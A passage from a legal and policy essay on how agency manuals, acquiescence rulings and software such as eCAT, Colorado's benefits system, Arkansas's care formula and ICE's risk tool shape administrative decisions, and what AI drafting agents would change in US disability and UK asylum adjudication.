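The Court considered POMS itself in *Washington State Department of Social and Health Services v. Guardianship Estate of Keffeler* (2003). Washington had been using foster children's Social Security benefits to repay itself for their care. The Court unanimously held that this did not violate a statute protecting benefits from creditors, relying partly on SSA's interpretation in POMS. It said such interpretations "warrant respect", though they did not come from formal rulemaking. The decision doesn't conflict with *Hansen*, because a manual can help persuade a court even if a claimant can't enforce it.

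Lower courts have had to decide whether a breach of HALLEX is grounds for overturning a decision. Winston Moore applied for disability benefits after badly injuring his right knee and leg in 1988. After several denials and appeals, his case went back to an administrative law judge who had already reviewed it twice. Under HALLEX it should have gone to a different judge. The same judge denied the claim a third time. In *Moore v. Apfel* (2000), the Ninth Circuit said that HALLEX "does not have the force and effect of law" and declined to consider the violation. The Third Circuit also treats HALLEX as unenforceable.

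The Fifth Circuit ruled differently the same year, in *Newton v. Apfel*. It agrees that HALLEX lacks the force of law, but it will send a case back if a breach of the manual prejudiced the claimant. Under this rule, Moore would still have had to show that the choice of judge harmed his case, which is hard to prove. Prejudice would be easier to show for a claimant who never saw a report that the judge relied on.

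Gray thinks the Fifth Circuit is right but should give a different reason. Agencies have long asked courts to give weight to their manuals under *Skidmore* and *Auer*, so claimants should be able to use the same doctrines when the agency ignores a manual that protects them. This seems fair, though *Kisor* has since narrowed *Auer*, and much of HALLEX deals with office procedure rather than the meaning of regulations. In a student comment published while Gray's was in press, Frederick Watson concluded that HALLEX is unenforceable under the APA's categories. Enforcement might also discourage SSA from writing down generous procedures.

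The split still appears to be open. The Fifth Circuit repeated its rule in *Morgan v. Colvin* (2015), and the Supreme Court has not taken up the question.

SSA expects its staff to follow HALLEX whether or not a court would enforce it. An agent that prepares hearing files should therefore follow the manual as carefully in California as in Texas, even though only the claimant in Texas could get a decision overturned for a breach. If its developers ranked sources by what courts will enforce, the agent would learn to skip the manual's protections where claimants have no remedy.

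### eCAT, IMAGEN and Insight

The Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT, takes state examiners through the five questions on a series of screens. SSA designed it to document the examiner's analysis and "ensure all relevant Agency policies are considered", according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011). From the examiner's answers, eCAT produces the Disability Determination Explanation, which officially records why SSA allowed or denied the claim and which judges read on appeal.

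*When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes eCAT as mandatory at the first decision, but that may not be true in every office. In a 2019 message, the Social Security Administration told users of a newer case system to record some of the reasoning in that system's case notes instead of in eCAT.

Some examiners using SSA's eCAT software were inadvertently letting Rule 204.00 direct a decision, so the agency made this impossible in version 9.0. Talbert objects that SSA changed how a regulation worked in practice without amending it, and argues that some design choices of this kind need public notice and comment. The example seems to be weak support for that argument, because the software blocked only what the regulations already ruled out. They state that the grid does not direct a result when a claimant has only nonexertional limitations.

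Talbert has a stronger point about the record. If eCAT has no place for a line of reasoning, the explanation won't contain it, and a court can't tell whether the examiner rejected that reasoning or had no way to record it. An AI agent drafting into the same fields would have the same problem, without the examiner's option of writing a note to a colleague.

IMAGEN (Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation) uses language processing and predictive analytics to organize a claimant's medical records, which can exceed 1,000 pages, and highlight the important evidence. Some state examiners use it for first decisions, first appeals and periodic reviews. IMAGEN deals with facts rather than law, so it doesn't need to rank legal sources, but it can affect which rule applies by influencing which evidence examiners notice. If an examiner misses a note about panic attacks on page 700, the claim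 may look like one about strength alone, and the grid may seem to direct a denial.

Administrative law judges and the Appeals Council use a different program, Insight, which checks draft decisions for weaknesses and inconsistencies in light of SSA's regulations. Insight checks a draft after a person has reasoned through the case, whereas eCAT controls how an examiner enters the reasoning.

### The policy search tool

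Government Executive (2025) reported that SSA's first general chatbot for staff used an OpenAI model with no training on SSA data, and that the agency had not tested it on SSA-specific questions.

The newer tool searches the agency's own documents. At a June 2026 conference, SSA's chief AI officer, Brian Peltier, said staff had struggled to find guidance in older systems and sometimes resorted to Google, MeriTalk reported. SSA loaded its policy documents into a vector database, which supports similarity search, and connected it to a language model. Employees ask questions in ordinary language and get answers with links to the underlying policy. Peltier said use had "exploded" and frontline staff consult the tool daily. It appears to be the Policy Assistant Tool, whose launch Federal News Network reported in May, as quoted in the blog post *National Hearing Centers To Close* (2026).

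Neither account explains how the tool ranks its results or whether it labels a passage as a regulation, a ruling or a manual instruction. They also leave open whether it identifies the claimant's circuit, removes rescinded documents, or covers HALLEX as well as POMS. SSA may have dealt with all of this. The links help, but only if an employee opens them and recognizes what kind of document the answer came from.

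The few public opinions about its accuracy are weak evidence. An anonymous commenter on the blog post *Future Of AI At Social Security?* (2026) described a policy tool that SSA had "fed" POMS as "hit or miss". Another wrote that some judges and decision writers still cite an acquiescence ruling that SSA has rescinded. That commenter expected AI to do the same, which is plausible.

SSA has also made the tool available to its other applications through a programming interface. A drafting agent could query it for the policy and use the answer without an employee opening the link. The agent would need a label showing which states each source covers, in addition to the usual labels for type and status.

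SSA is now considering AI agents. Peltier called agentic AI ready for mission use, but warned that it can behave unexpectedly and needs constant testing, including on samples of live work. On August 14 the agency published a *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026), seeking ideas on using "AI and agentic AI capabilities" across its programs. Responses of up to six pages were due on September 28. SSA listed five areas of interest: choosing projects, hiring, technical architecture, training staff, and governance. It mentioned data readiness and accountability but did not ask how an agent should handle texts of different legal force. SSA could easily add that question, and its own documents are a good test case.

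### A denial in New Jersey

The Social Security Administration's *DI 25025.010 Using Rule 204.00 as a Framework for a Determination* (2024), a section of POMS, gives examiners a model denial. The claimant is 30, finished high school and worked as a clerk in a food mart. A robbery there two years ago left the claimant too anxious to work with the public. Medication helps, and the claimant can still get along with coworkers and supervisors. According to POMS, these limitations do not significantly erode the range of unskilled jobs, so Rule 204.00, used as a framework, supports a denial. The example contains no evidence about actual jobs.

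Suppose this claimant lives in Newark, New Jersey, which is in the Third Circuit. That court rejected a similar denial in *Sykes v. Apfel* (2000). Sykes had several job-related injuries and was blind in the left eye. According to the opinion on Justia, an administrative law judge used the grid as a framework and denied the claim "without referring to a vocational expert or other evidence". The judge reasoned that Sykes could do light work and that losing the sight of one eye ruled out few light jobs.

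The Third Circuit objected that the grid has authority only over facts SSA established through rulemaking, and that calling the regulation a framework does not extend it to other facts. The Supreme Court had allowed SSA to use the grid instead of expert testimony because the agency had established by rule what jobs exist for people with a given level of strength. SSA had never established by rule how many of those jobs a person with one working eye can do. It therefore needed evidence, or had to warn the claimant that it would treat the point as settled and give him a chance to respond.

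The Social Security Administration responded with *Acquiescence Ruling 01-1(3)*, which is still on its list of Third Circuit rulings. The ruling applies to claimants who live in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania or the U.S. Virgin Islands. Before denying a claim like this one at the fifth question, the adjudicator must obtain vocational evidence or give the claimant notice and a chance to respond. The only exception is when a Social Security Ruling already explains how the particular limitation affects the range of jobs, and the adjudicator must then cite that ruling.

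SSA reprints the acquiescence ruling in POMS, so the manual contains both the model denial and the ruling that overrides it in New Jersey. Labeling both "POMS" would hide the fact that one overrides the other there.

#### What a search would probably return

An examiner might type, "Can I use Rule 204.00 to deny a 30-year-old with anxiety who can't work with the public?" The model denial matches almost every word of the question and would very likely come first. The general POMS section on the grid would probably come next, followed by a passage in which the Social Security Administration (2024) tells adjudicators to use Rule 204.00 when a claimant has only nonexertional limitations. Their agreement could make the answer look well supported, but all three passages state the same national policy.

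The acquiescence ruling would probably rank lower because it discusses "grid rules" and an eroded "occupational base", and its subject is an eye injury. The examiner's question doesn't mention New Jersey either, because people rarely type what they take for granted. The POMS page with the model denial lists the ruling among the citations at the top, where an examiner reading the whole page could notice it. If the system splits the page into passages, the model denial is separated from that citation.

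This is a prediction from how similarity search generally works, and SSA could check it in an afternoon. It should ask the tool the question for claimants in several states. Roughly 7 percent of Americans live in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, where the acquiescence ruling applies. A tool that never used the ruling would still give the right answer for more than nine in ten people, so a high average score would prove little.

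#### What the examiner must do

The examiner should first check where the claimant lives. The office's location isn't a reliable guide, because SSA is moving claims into national workflows and someone in another state may handle a New Jersey file. If the claimant lives in New Jersey, the acquiescence ruling applies, and the examiner has three ways to support a denial.

The first is to use vocational evidence. The examiner could search the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, an old Labor Department catalog of jobs, for unskilled jobs with no public contact. The second is to notify the claimant that SSA intends to treat the range of jobs as largely unaffected, and wait for a response.

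The third is to cite a Social Security Ruling that covers the limitation. Ruling 85-15 is the obvious candidate, since it discusses mental impairments and describes unskilled jobs as mostly involving objects rather than people. The examiner still has to check that it fits the facts of the claim. In *Allen v. Barnhart*, the Third Circuit agreed that SSA can generally rely on a ruling instead of an expert, but sent the case back because the judge had misapplied the ruling. An examiner who cited 85-15 just because it mentions mental impairments would make the same mistake.

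The claimant may still lose, because the acquiescence ruling changes what SSA has to show before denying the claim but does not entitle anyone to benefits.

#### What a judge may do

If the claimant asks for a hearing, the judge looks at the evidence afresh. The judge might find that the anxiety also prevents the claimant from responding properly to supervisors. The case would then resemble another example on the same POMS page, in which SSA allows the claim of a 35-year-old former dishwasher who can't meet the basic demands of unskilled work. A judge who agrees with the examiner about the claimant's abilities still needs support for a denial, and can't avoid the acquiescence ruling by deciding that *Sykes* was wrong.

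HALLEX seems to require more than the acquiescence ruling does. A section last updated in August 2014 says judges must take a vocational expert's testimony if an acquiescence ruling requires it, and lists 01-1(3) as an example (Social Security Administration, 2014). But the ruling itself also allows a judge to rely on the job catalog, or to give notice and a chance to respond. A judge who relied on the catalog alone would satisfy the ruling but arguably breach HALLEX. On Gray's account, the Third Circuit would not overturn the decision for that breach. It would still be prudent to call the expert, who can say how many jobs remain for someone who must avoid the public.

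#### Where an agent would go wrong

An agent that drafts from the top results would probably copy the model denial. The draft would look correct because it would cite the right rule number, use "framework" properly and link to official policy. eCAT wouldn't block the draft, because it stops examiners from letting Rule 204.00 direct a decision, and the draft uses the rule as a framework. A reviewer who followed the link would find the model denial, worded almost identically. The denial would still be defective in New Jersey, and the claimant might wait months for an appeal to correct it.

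An agent that has learned to put courts above manuals could make the opposite mistake by applying *Sykes* too broadly. It might apply the case to a claimant in Ohio, where national policy still governs and the model denial remains a proper guide. In New Jersey, it might miss the exception for Social Security Rulings and tell the examiner that an expert is required.

A more capable agent might notice the gap but fill it too quickly. Told that a denial needs vocational evidence, it could list three plausible jobs from the catalog without checking what they involve, or pick an occupation that an emergency message forbids. It is safer to establish the claimant's state and limitations, find the acquiescence rulings for that state, and only then search for jobs, leaving the result open until the agent has the evidence. If the agent can't find evidence that fits, it should return the file to the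 examiner with the fifth question unanswered.

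## Software that turned policy into fixed rules

An examiner in New Jersey can refuse to sign a defective draft from an AI agent. Officials in Colorado and at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could also reject what older, simpler software produced, yet they approved most of it. Lawyers who ask whether a program is a rule or only advice usually start with whether officials can reject its output, so how often officials do so matters.

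### Colorado: nine hundred wrong rules

Starting in September 2004, Colorado used one computer system to decide who could get Medicaid, food stamps and other benefits. State programmers translated the law into "decision tables", and a contractor built the engine that applied the tables to each applicant. County workers entered the facts, reviewed the result and issued the final decision.

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) reports that by April 2007 the programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the tables. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no federal or state law imposed. Another turned down pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". Colorado law lets people with drug convictions receive food stamps unless a court found that they had misused the benefits, but the system cut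 off people with past drug problems anyway. Some errors favored applicants, such as one that gave college students food stamps without their working the 20 hours a week that federal law required.

Workers who spotted an error could enter fictitious data to get around it, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. A state audit in 2006 still found at least one error in 72 percent of the food stamp applications it sampled and in 41 percent of the Medicaid cases. The *Denver Post* wrote about the cancer patients in May 2005, but the programmers did not correct the rule until March 2007.

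The system also kept no record of how it had reached a decision. Citron imagines a woman who spends two weeks at her sister's house and then lives on the street. Federal law treats her as homeless but the system does not, so she may get fewer food stamps than she is owed. Neither she nor the worker can tell whether the worker entered her stay wrongly or the table contained a bad rule.

Lawyers for the applicants filed a class action, and the federal government demanded more than $10 million for overpaid food stamps. Colorado repaid $9.4 million in 2008 for errors in processing food stamps, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026).

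Citron argues that the programmers had made new policy, though most probably meant only to translate the old one. The decision tables had no legal authority, so they would not appear in an order of authority, yet they produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Citron blames the reviewers' failure on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it. Studies have found that people do this even when they suspect a malfunction. The workarounds suggest a second reason: some workers saw the error but had no honest way to correct it.

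### Arkansas: a formula replaces the nurses

Arkansas pays for home helpers who feed, wash and turn people with severe disabilities. For about 17 years, nurses from the state's Department of Human Services assessed each person and used their judgment to set the weekly hours of help, commonly up to 56, according to a case summary by Midpage (2017). In 2016 the department switched to a formula that sorted people into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours, and the nurses could no longer adjust the result.

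The people affected alleged that their hours fell by an average of 43 percent, and described going without food and lying in soiled clothing. Seven of them were still parties to the case in 2019. Their lawyer, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, obtained the algorithm as a 21-page printout.

Arkansas law required the department to give public notice of a new rule. The notice it published in late 2015 described a plan to combine two programs and, the plaintiffs said, never mentioned the formula. In November 2017 the state supreme court upheld a temporary order protecting the plaintiffs' hours, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. The court decided only that the plaintiffs would probably win.

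The plaintiffs won on May 14, 2018, when Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm until it properly adopted rules allowing its use, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). That week the department proposed an emergency rule to bring the algorithm back without public notice. Griffen suspended the emergency rule and found the department in contempt, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The department appealed but also issued a new rule, and in April 2019 the state supreme court dismissed the appeal as moot (Leagle's *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019)).

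*Ledgerwood* is a narrower precedent than it first appears. The courts decided under state law that the public hadn't received proper notice of the formula. They did not have to decide whether software can be a rule, because the department had put the formula through a kind of rulemaking. Proper notice would have let people object before the cuts, but the department could have heard their objections and still adopted the same tiers.

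### ICE: a tool that stopped recommending release

When ICE officers arrest someone for deportation, they can often choose whether to detain or release the person, and they are supposed to consider whether the person is dangerous or likely to flee. Since 2012 they have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment, which scores both risks and recommends what to do. Officers and their supervisors then accept or override the recommendation.

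ICE removed the program's option to recommend bond in about February 2015 and its option to recommend release in about June 2017, according to a court declaration filed by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020). After that, the program could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor.

The second change happened on a single day, June 5, 2017, so the legal scholar David Hausman could measure its effect by comparing decisions made shortly before and shortly after that date, on the assumption that the people arrested were otherwise much alike. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that releases fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent.

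Officers could still release people, but they hardly ever overrode a recommendation to detain, before or after the change. While the tool still recommended release for some people, they overrode those recommendations well over half the time. After the change, supervisors became more likely to reverse officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice. Criminal court judges, by contrast, overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain in one study that Hausman cites. Hausman suggests that ICE officers may follow the tool more closely because they answer to supervisors and judges don't.

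The study can't show how much of the drop came from the missing option, because ICE changed the flight-risk scores at the same time and also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. This makes little difference to the people detained, since all of these were changes to the software.

Outsiders learned of the change slowly. Reuters reported it in 2018, and the NYCLU confirmed it through records requests and sued in 2020 (The Intercept, 2020). *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) was the first publication to show how the program calculated its recommendations. A memo ordering officers to stop releasing people would have given lawyers a text to challenge under the binding-norm test. ICE got much of the same effect by changing its software, without issuing a document the public could read.

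### Simplexity in the public assistants

Some agencies use software to explain the law directly to the public. USCIS, the immigration benefits agency, has a virtual assistant called Emma. *Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2023) reports that Emma had by then answered more than 35 million questions from more than 11 million people. Taxpayers can use the Internal Revenue Service's Interactive Tax Assistant to answer questions about their situation and get an answer on, for example, whether they can take a deduction.

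Blank and Osofsky reviewed every federal agency's tools of this kind between 2019 and 2023, partly for ACUS, and interviewed the officials who ran the most developed ones. They found that the tools sometimes presented unsettled law as clear, added the agency's own interpretation without saying so, or left out exceptions and requirements. They call this "simplexity," which means the agency presents complex law as though it were simple without making the law itself any simpler. The tax assistant's simplifications sometimes helped taxpayers and sometimes hurt them.

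Citron gives an example of a law that is easily treated this way. As of 2008, unemployed adults without children could get food stamps for only three months, but the rule had six exceptions, which referred to other exceptions, which referred to still more. If a chatbot told such a person that the limit is three months, the answer would be clear and easy to check against the statute's main sentence, but someone covered by an exception would probably read it and not apply.

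A chatbot's answer can settle the outcome even if no official enforces it. The companies in Parrillo's study could pay a lawyer to tell them that guidance wasn't binding, but most of Emma's users can't. They also get little warning that the answer has limited legal authority. No agency published an archive of its tool's past answers, so a person who relied on one might later be unable to prove what it was. The agencies' officials generally did not think their tools could be wrong, and they mostly measured whether users found them easy to use.

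Blank and Osofsky did not interview users, so how often people act on a wrong answer is unknown. Their report led ACUS to adopt twenty recommendations in June 2022. Their own proposals include having agencies tell users when the law is unsettled or differs from the answer, keep a public archive, and let people rely on the answers as a defense against penalties.

*Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky 2025) returns to Emma and the tax assistant as the two best-developed examples. Both date from before agencies widely used language models.

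### When is software a legislative rule?

If a computer program counts as a legislative rule, a federal agency normally has to take public comments before using it. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't limit rules to ordinary documents, and the D.C. Circuit once struck down a policy that the EPA had announced in a press release. The disagreement is about which programs bind people enough to qualify.

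*Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2019) predicts that whether software counts as a legislative rule will depend largely on how far a human takes part in the decision. Engstrom and Ho don't find this very reassuring, because the degree of human involvement is a matter of opinion and can change whenever office habits change. Court decisions have also gone both ways. In *McLouth Steel v. Thomas* (1988), the EPA argued that a computer model it had used to predict a company's hazardous waste levels was "not solely determinative" and was only one of many tools. The D.C. Circuit agreed that officials kept some discretion but still held that the model was a legislative rule. In 2007, the same court refused to treat EPA agreements with livestock farms as a rule, even though the agency had no discretion left after promising not to enforce the law for a time.

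*The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence* (Haim, 2024) reports that Cary Coglianese and David Lehr ask whether a program supports a decision or determines it. Haim objects that an agency's description of its program may not match how staff use it. Staff can come to treat a supporting tool as decisive, or start ignoring a tool that was supposed to decide.

Haim would require notice and comment for a program that decides cases outright or strongly dictates what frontline staff do, because it is a binding rule, but not for one with a "robust and well-constructed override scheme." Michigan's unemployment agency used software that flagged people for fraud. Haim thinks this would have been acceptable if someone had properly reviewed each case, but the system sent out the enforcement actions automatically. Like ACUS, Haim would let an agency restrict its frontline staff as long as someone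 higher up can change the result.

This is close to the distinction in the title of Peter Henderson and Mark Krass's article *Algorithmic Rulemaking v. Algorithmic Guidance*, which Haim cites in support of the override test. An algorithmic rule settles the case, while algorithmic guidance gives the official a starting point they can depart from for good reason. The same program could be either one, depending on the office that uses it.

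Talbert, whose criticism of the Social Security tool eCAT concerned the reasoning it leaves out of the record, would require three conditions before treating a program's design as a possible rule:

1. Officials must use the program for decisions that affect benefits, liberty or other protected interests.
2. Its structure limits the lawful lines of reasoning open to them, across all cases.
3. That structure becomes part of the official record that courts review.

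Talbert considers ICE a clearer example than eCAT, because ICE removed a possible outcome, while eCAT only guides the reasoning. When a program meets all three conditions, the agency should at least disclose the design features that shape decisions, and it should consider notice and comment before any major change to them.

Most of these writers would not require comments on every program. Engstrom and Ho point out that the comment process is slow and would discourage useful tools. The process can also tell the public very little. When the Social Security Administration took comments before using a model to pick out disability claims for quick approval, it said only that the model would score claims on factors such as medical history. Haim adds that even a successful lawsuit may achieve little, because staff can keep following a program after a court declares it non-binding.

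### An override that nobody uses

Suppose a benefits agency requires its examiners to open every claim in an AI agent, which reads the file and drafts a decision. Each screen has a button for rejecting the draft. In a year the examiners receive 40,000 drafts and reject 20, or 0.05 percent.

That figure alone doesn't show that the agent binds anyone, because the drafts may simply be good. Engstrom and Ho propose a way to find out, which they call prospective benchmarking: the agency sets aside a random sample of cases for people to decide without the software. Suppose those examiners reach a different result from the agent in 4 percent of the sample. Across the office, then, examiners would have disagreed with about 1,600 drafts if they had worked alone, but they rejected only 20. A rough measure of how much of their own judgment the draft displaces is

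1 − (share of drafts rejected) / (share of cases decided differently without a draft)

or 1 − 0.05/4, which is almost 99 percent. Some of that will be honest persuasion, since a good draft can change an examiner's mind. An agency could estimate how much by asking a third examiner, who doesn't know which decision came from the agent, to judge the disputed files.

The overall rate can also mislead. At ICE, officers readily overrode the tool to detain people but almost never to release them, and an average of the two would have hidden this. An agency should therefore count rejections separately for drafts that favor the claimant and drafts that don't. It should also count how many rejections survive a supervisor's review.

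The agent could count as a legislative rule. Coglianese and Lehr ask whether a system supports decisions or determines them, and this one supports them in the agency's description but determines them in practice. The human Engstrom and Ho look for is present, but *McLouth* suggests that a court could find a rule even where officials had other tools and sometimes used them. Haim's test depends on why nobody overrides the agent. The override isn't robust if rejecting a draft means writing two pages and explaining a missed target to a supervisor. The agency has a better argument if rejection takes one click and a sentence, though Haim accepts that override rates can be evidence of binding effect whatever the design.

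The agent easily fits Talbert's first and third conditions. The second is harder to meet, because the examiner can type any lawful reasoning into the draft. Read strictly, Talbert's test would cover a form with a missing box but not an agent that controls nearly every outcome. The test would work better if the second condition also covered software that leaves every line of reasoning open but reliably steers people away from some.

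A program that everyone obeys is not necessarily a new rule, because it may only be applying or interpreting existing duties. The unused override becomes a legal problem when the agent treats as binding a manual policy that officials were supposed to be able to depart from, or when it applies a rule that no legal text contains, as in Colorado. To assess its risk, an agency should therefore check what the 40,000 drafts relied on as well as how many its examiners rejected.

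The simplest response, a banner over each draft saying that it is only advice, probably wouldn't help. Haim cites a 2021 experiment by Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača on the kind of warning the Wisconsin Supreme Court requires when judges see a computer's risk score. Reminding people that the algorithm was only one source of information did not change how much they relied on it. The result may not carry over exactly to an examiner reading legal prose, but the notices on the FDA's guidance did not stop the agency's own reviewers from treating it as binding.

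A banner doesn't make it easier to disagree with a draft. An agency could do more by giving examiners time to read the file before they see the draft, or by having the agent list the strongest argument against its own result. Haim similarly suggests software that points out when an official's decision doesn't address an applicant's reason for departing from guidance.

### What a language-model agent changes

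The older programs could use only the inputs their designers had chosen. If a disabled man in Arkansas fell more often than others in his tier, the formula couldn't account for it unless falls were one of those inputs. A language-model agent can read a nurse's note about the falls, explain why they matter and recommend more hours than the tier allows. An agent given the statute might also have noticed that it didn't contain Colorado's income limit for cancer patients. In this respect an agent is closer to the nurses than to the formula that replaced them, and an agency could use one to restore some of the flexibility that earlier software removed.

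People could find the rule in the older programs once they had the code, as De Liban did with his 21 pages. Colorado's programmers fixed their tables one entry at a time and described each correction in release notes, so Citron could count more than 900 of them and compare examples with the law. Nobody can look up how much weight an AI agent gives a manual compared with a regulation, because that depends on its training, its instructions, the passages it retrieves and even the wording of the question. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues mention a state agency that said its AI system had "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If so, the state has no table of those rules to check for errors.

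An agent's written reasons only partly make up for this. They give a claimant something to respond to, which Colorado's notices often did not. But a draft can cite the regulation when the outcome came from a sentence in the manual, and a reader would have no way to know.

Changes are also harder to see with a language model. Someone at ICE decided to remove the release option, and the change had a known date, so Hausman could measure its effect. A vendor's update to a language model might make an agent follow manuals more strictly without anyone at the agency choosing or noticing the change. To avoid the unacknowledged changes that *Fox* forbids, the agency would at a minimum need to record which version of the model drafted each decision and compare results before and after an update.

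Haim thinks a model's internal weights are unsuitable for public comment, and a commenter would probably have little to say about billions of numbers. The agency could instead publish the instructions it gives the agent, including which sources should prevail and when the agent should recommend a departure. People could comment on those, as they could have commented on the Arkansas tiers. The instructions would describe only what the agency wants the agent to do, so the agency would still have to check that the drafts follow them.

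## British asylum decisions: policy that officials must normally follow

Americans who challenge an agency's manual in court usually argue that officials follow it too closely. In Britain, people can also win by showing that officials didn't follow it. American agencies bind their staff through guidance too, but the staff mostly owe that duty to their employer, whereas a British applicant can ask a court to enforce it.

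English judges have developed two rules about policy that are in tension. Officials may not apply a policy so rigidly that they stop using their discretion, which lawyers call fettering it. They must also follow a published policy unless they have a good reason not to. Both rules apply to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which decides asylum claims. It now gives its caseworkers AI tools for summarizing interviews and searching policy.

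### The £25 limit

The leading case on rigid policies concerned grants for gas cylinders. A 1966 Act allowed the Board of Trade to pay businesses grants toward new machinery, normally 20 percent of the cost. The British Oxygen Company spent more than £4 million on cylinders in three years, but each cylinder cost about £20, and the Board had decided not to pay grants on items under £25. The company argued that the Board couldn't replace its discretion with a fixed limit.

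The company lost that argument in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Lord Reid saw no great difference between a policy and a rule. He said a ministry that has dealt with many similar applications will almost certainly have a policy precise enough to call a rule, and he had no objection if the ministry was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". It could do this through written submissions. The officials had met this requirement because they had considered everything the company told them.

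Viscount Dilhorne, who also ruled against the company, doubted that even this was necessary. He thought it "somewhat pointless" to consider applications that were bound to fail under the policy, though people could still ask for the policy to change.

This duty is lighter than the one the D.C. Circuit imposed in the gas shortage case, where the Commission had to defend its ranking each time as if it had never issued one. An AI agent could apply the £25 limit in every file without breaking Lord Reid's rule, as long as it recognized new arguments and passed them to someone who could act on them.

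### A secret policy

The Home Office had long published a policy on detaining foreign nationals before deportation, with a presumption in favor of release. After bad publicity in April 2006, the Home Office secretly adopted a near-blanket ban on releasing foreign prisoners. Officials directed caseworkers to give other reasons for detention that seemed to fit the published policy. Walumba Lumba, from the Democratic Republic of Congo, was due to leave prison that June after a sentence for wounding. He spent almost 56 months in immigration detention.

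The UK Supreme Court held in *Walumba Lumba (Congo) 1 and 2 v Secretary of State* (2011) that the Home Office could have a policy on whom it would normally detain, but not a secret policy that contradicted the published one and allowed almost no releases. By six to three, the justices held that Lumba's detention was false imprisonment, even though officials could lawfully have detained him under the published policy. A different majority awarded him only £1 because he had lost nothing.

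An official can therefore act unlawfully by applying the wrong policy, even if the result is permissible. Checking only whether an AI agent's outcomes match those of experienced caseworkers would miss this kind of error.

### A missing bank statement

In February 2012 a student from India named Mandalia applied to extend his visa. The Immigration Rules required bank statements showing that he had held at least £5,400 for 28 consecutive days. His statement covered only 22 days, though his balance never fell below £11,000. Officials refused the application without asking for further statements.

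An instruction told caseworkers to ask for missing evidence, such as bank statements "missing from a series", and to give the applicant the benefit of any doubt about whether the evidence existed. The applicant, Mandalia, had submitted a bank statement that was numbered sheet 64 and opened with a balance brought forward, so an earlier sheet plainly existed. The government's lawyers argued that a statement could be missing from a series only if the applicant had submitted statements from both before and after it.

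In the UK Supreme Court's *Mandalia v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2015), Lord Wilson rejected this argument even at its "high level of pedantry" and held that the refusal was unlawful. It didn't matter that Mandalia hadn't known about the instruction when officials refused him. Lord Wilson relied on a passage in *Lumba* that gives everyone a right to have their case considered under whatever lawful policy the government adopts. The government offered no good reason for departing from the instruction, so the outcome depended on what the instruction meant, which the justices decided for themselves. Earlier judges had sometimes accepted the Home Secretary's reading unless it was unreasonable, which is close to *Auer* deference.

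An agent that disregarded the instruction because the Immigration Rules ranked above it would also have refused Mandalia's application. The two texts didn't conflict, because the Rules set the test and the instruction set out what caseworkers should do before applying it. Ann Hansen, who lost Social Security payments after an official ignored the claims manual, might have had a stronger case in a British court.

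### How the two rules fit together

A caseworker must follow the policy unless there is a good reason to depart from it. This exception keeps the duty from fettering the caseworker's discretion. Emerson's view that guidance gives American officials a "privileged" reason to follow it is similar, but British courts enforce the duty to follow policy.

Neither *Lumba* nor *Mandalia* defines a good reason. A caseworker's dislike of the policy presumably isn't one, but unusual facts that the policy's writers didn't foresee could be. The policy must also be lawful. Bantleman (2021) describes the Supreme Court's test in *A v. SSHD*, under which a policy is unlawful if it authorizes, approves or encourages unlawful conduct by those who apply it.

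Courts have continued to uphold this duty. Knights (2011), in *Case Comment*, reports that the Supreme Court confirmed it within months of *Lumba*, and in January 2025 the High Court cited the UK Supreme Court's reasoning in *Mandalia* in a case against a city council. One unexplained departure from policy could be enough for a claimant to succeed in Britain, whereas an agency's long record of following its guidance can help a claimant in the United States.

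### What a caseworker has to apply

Asylum decisions depend on conditions in the claimant's country as well as on law and policy. The Home Office publishes country policy and information notes, which combine evidence about a country with the department's view of how caseworkers should treat common types of claim. The Upper Tribunal, which hears second-level immigration appeals, also uses selected cases to make findings about a country for later cases to follow. These country guidance decisions are marked "CG".

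| Source | Who makes it | Caseworkers | Tribunals and courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Parliament | Must follow | Must follow |
| Immigration Rules | The Home Secretary; Parliament can disapprove them | Must follow | Apply them, but statute prevails |
| Policy instruction | Home Office | Must follow unless there is a good reason not to | Decide what it means; a court can enforce it |
| Country policy note | Home Office | Must normally follow the policy; must weigh the evidence | Treat it as evidence |
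| Country guidance decision | Upper Tribunal | Must follow unless there are very strong grounds not to | Tribunals have the same duty; higher courts can overturn it |

Country guidance is an unusual kind of precedent because it settles facts that can change. In *SG (Iraq)* (2012), the Court of Appeal held that caseworkers and tribunal judges must follow it unless they have very strong grounds, supported by cogent evidence, not to. A newer report that merely reaches a different conclusion is unlikely to be enough.

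### The Home Office's two tools

Asylum Case Summarisation uses a language model to summarize interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that finds and summarizes country policy notes and the answers to officials' requests for country information. Caseworkers are supposed to open the full note before relying on it.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of a summary tool and a search tool between May and December 2024. The summary tool's pilot had two eight-week phases. Sixty caseworkers used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, while 15 worked without it in each. Users reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 percent, which implies that the others took about 72 minutes. In the search tool's pilot, 50 caseworkers used the tool and 30 worked without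 it. Users saved 37 minutes per case, mostly while writing decisions.

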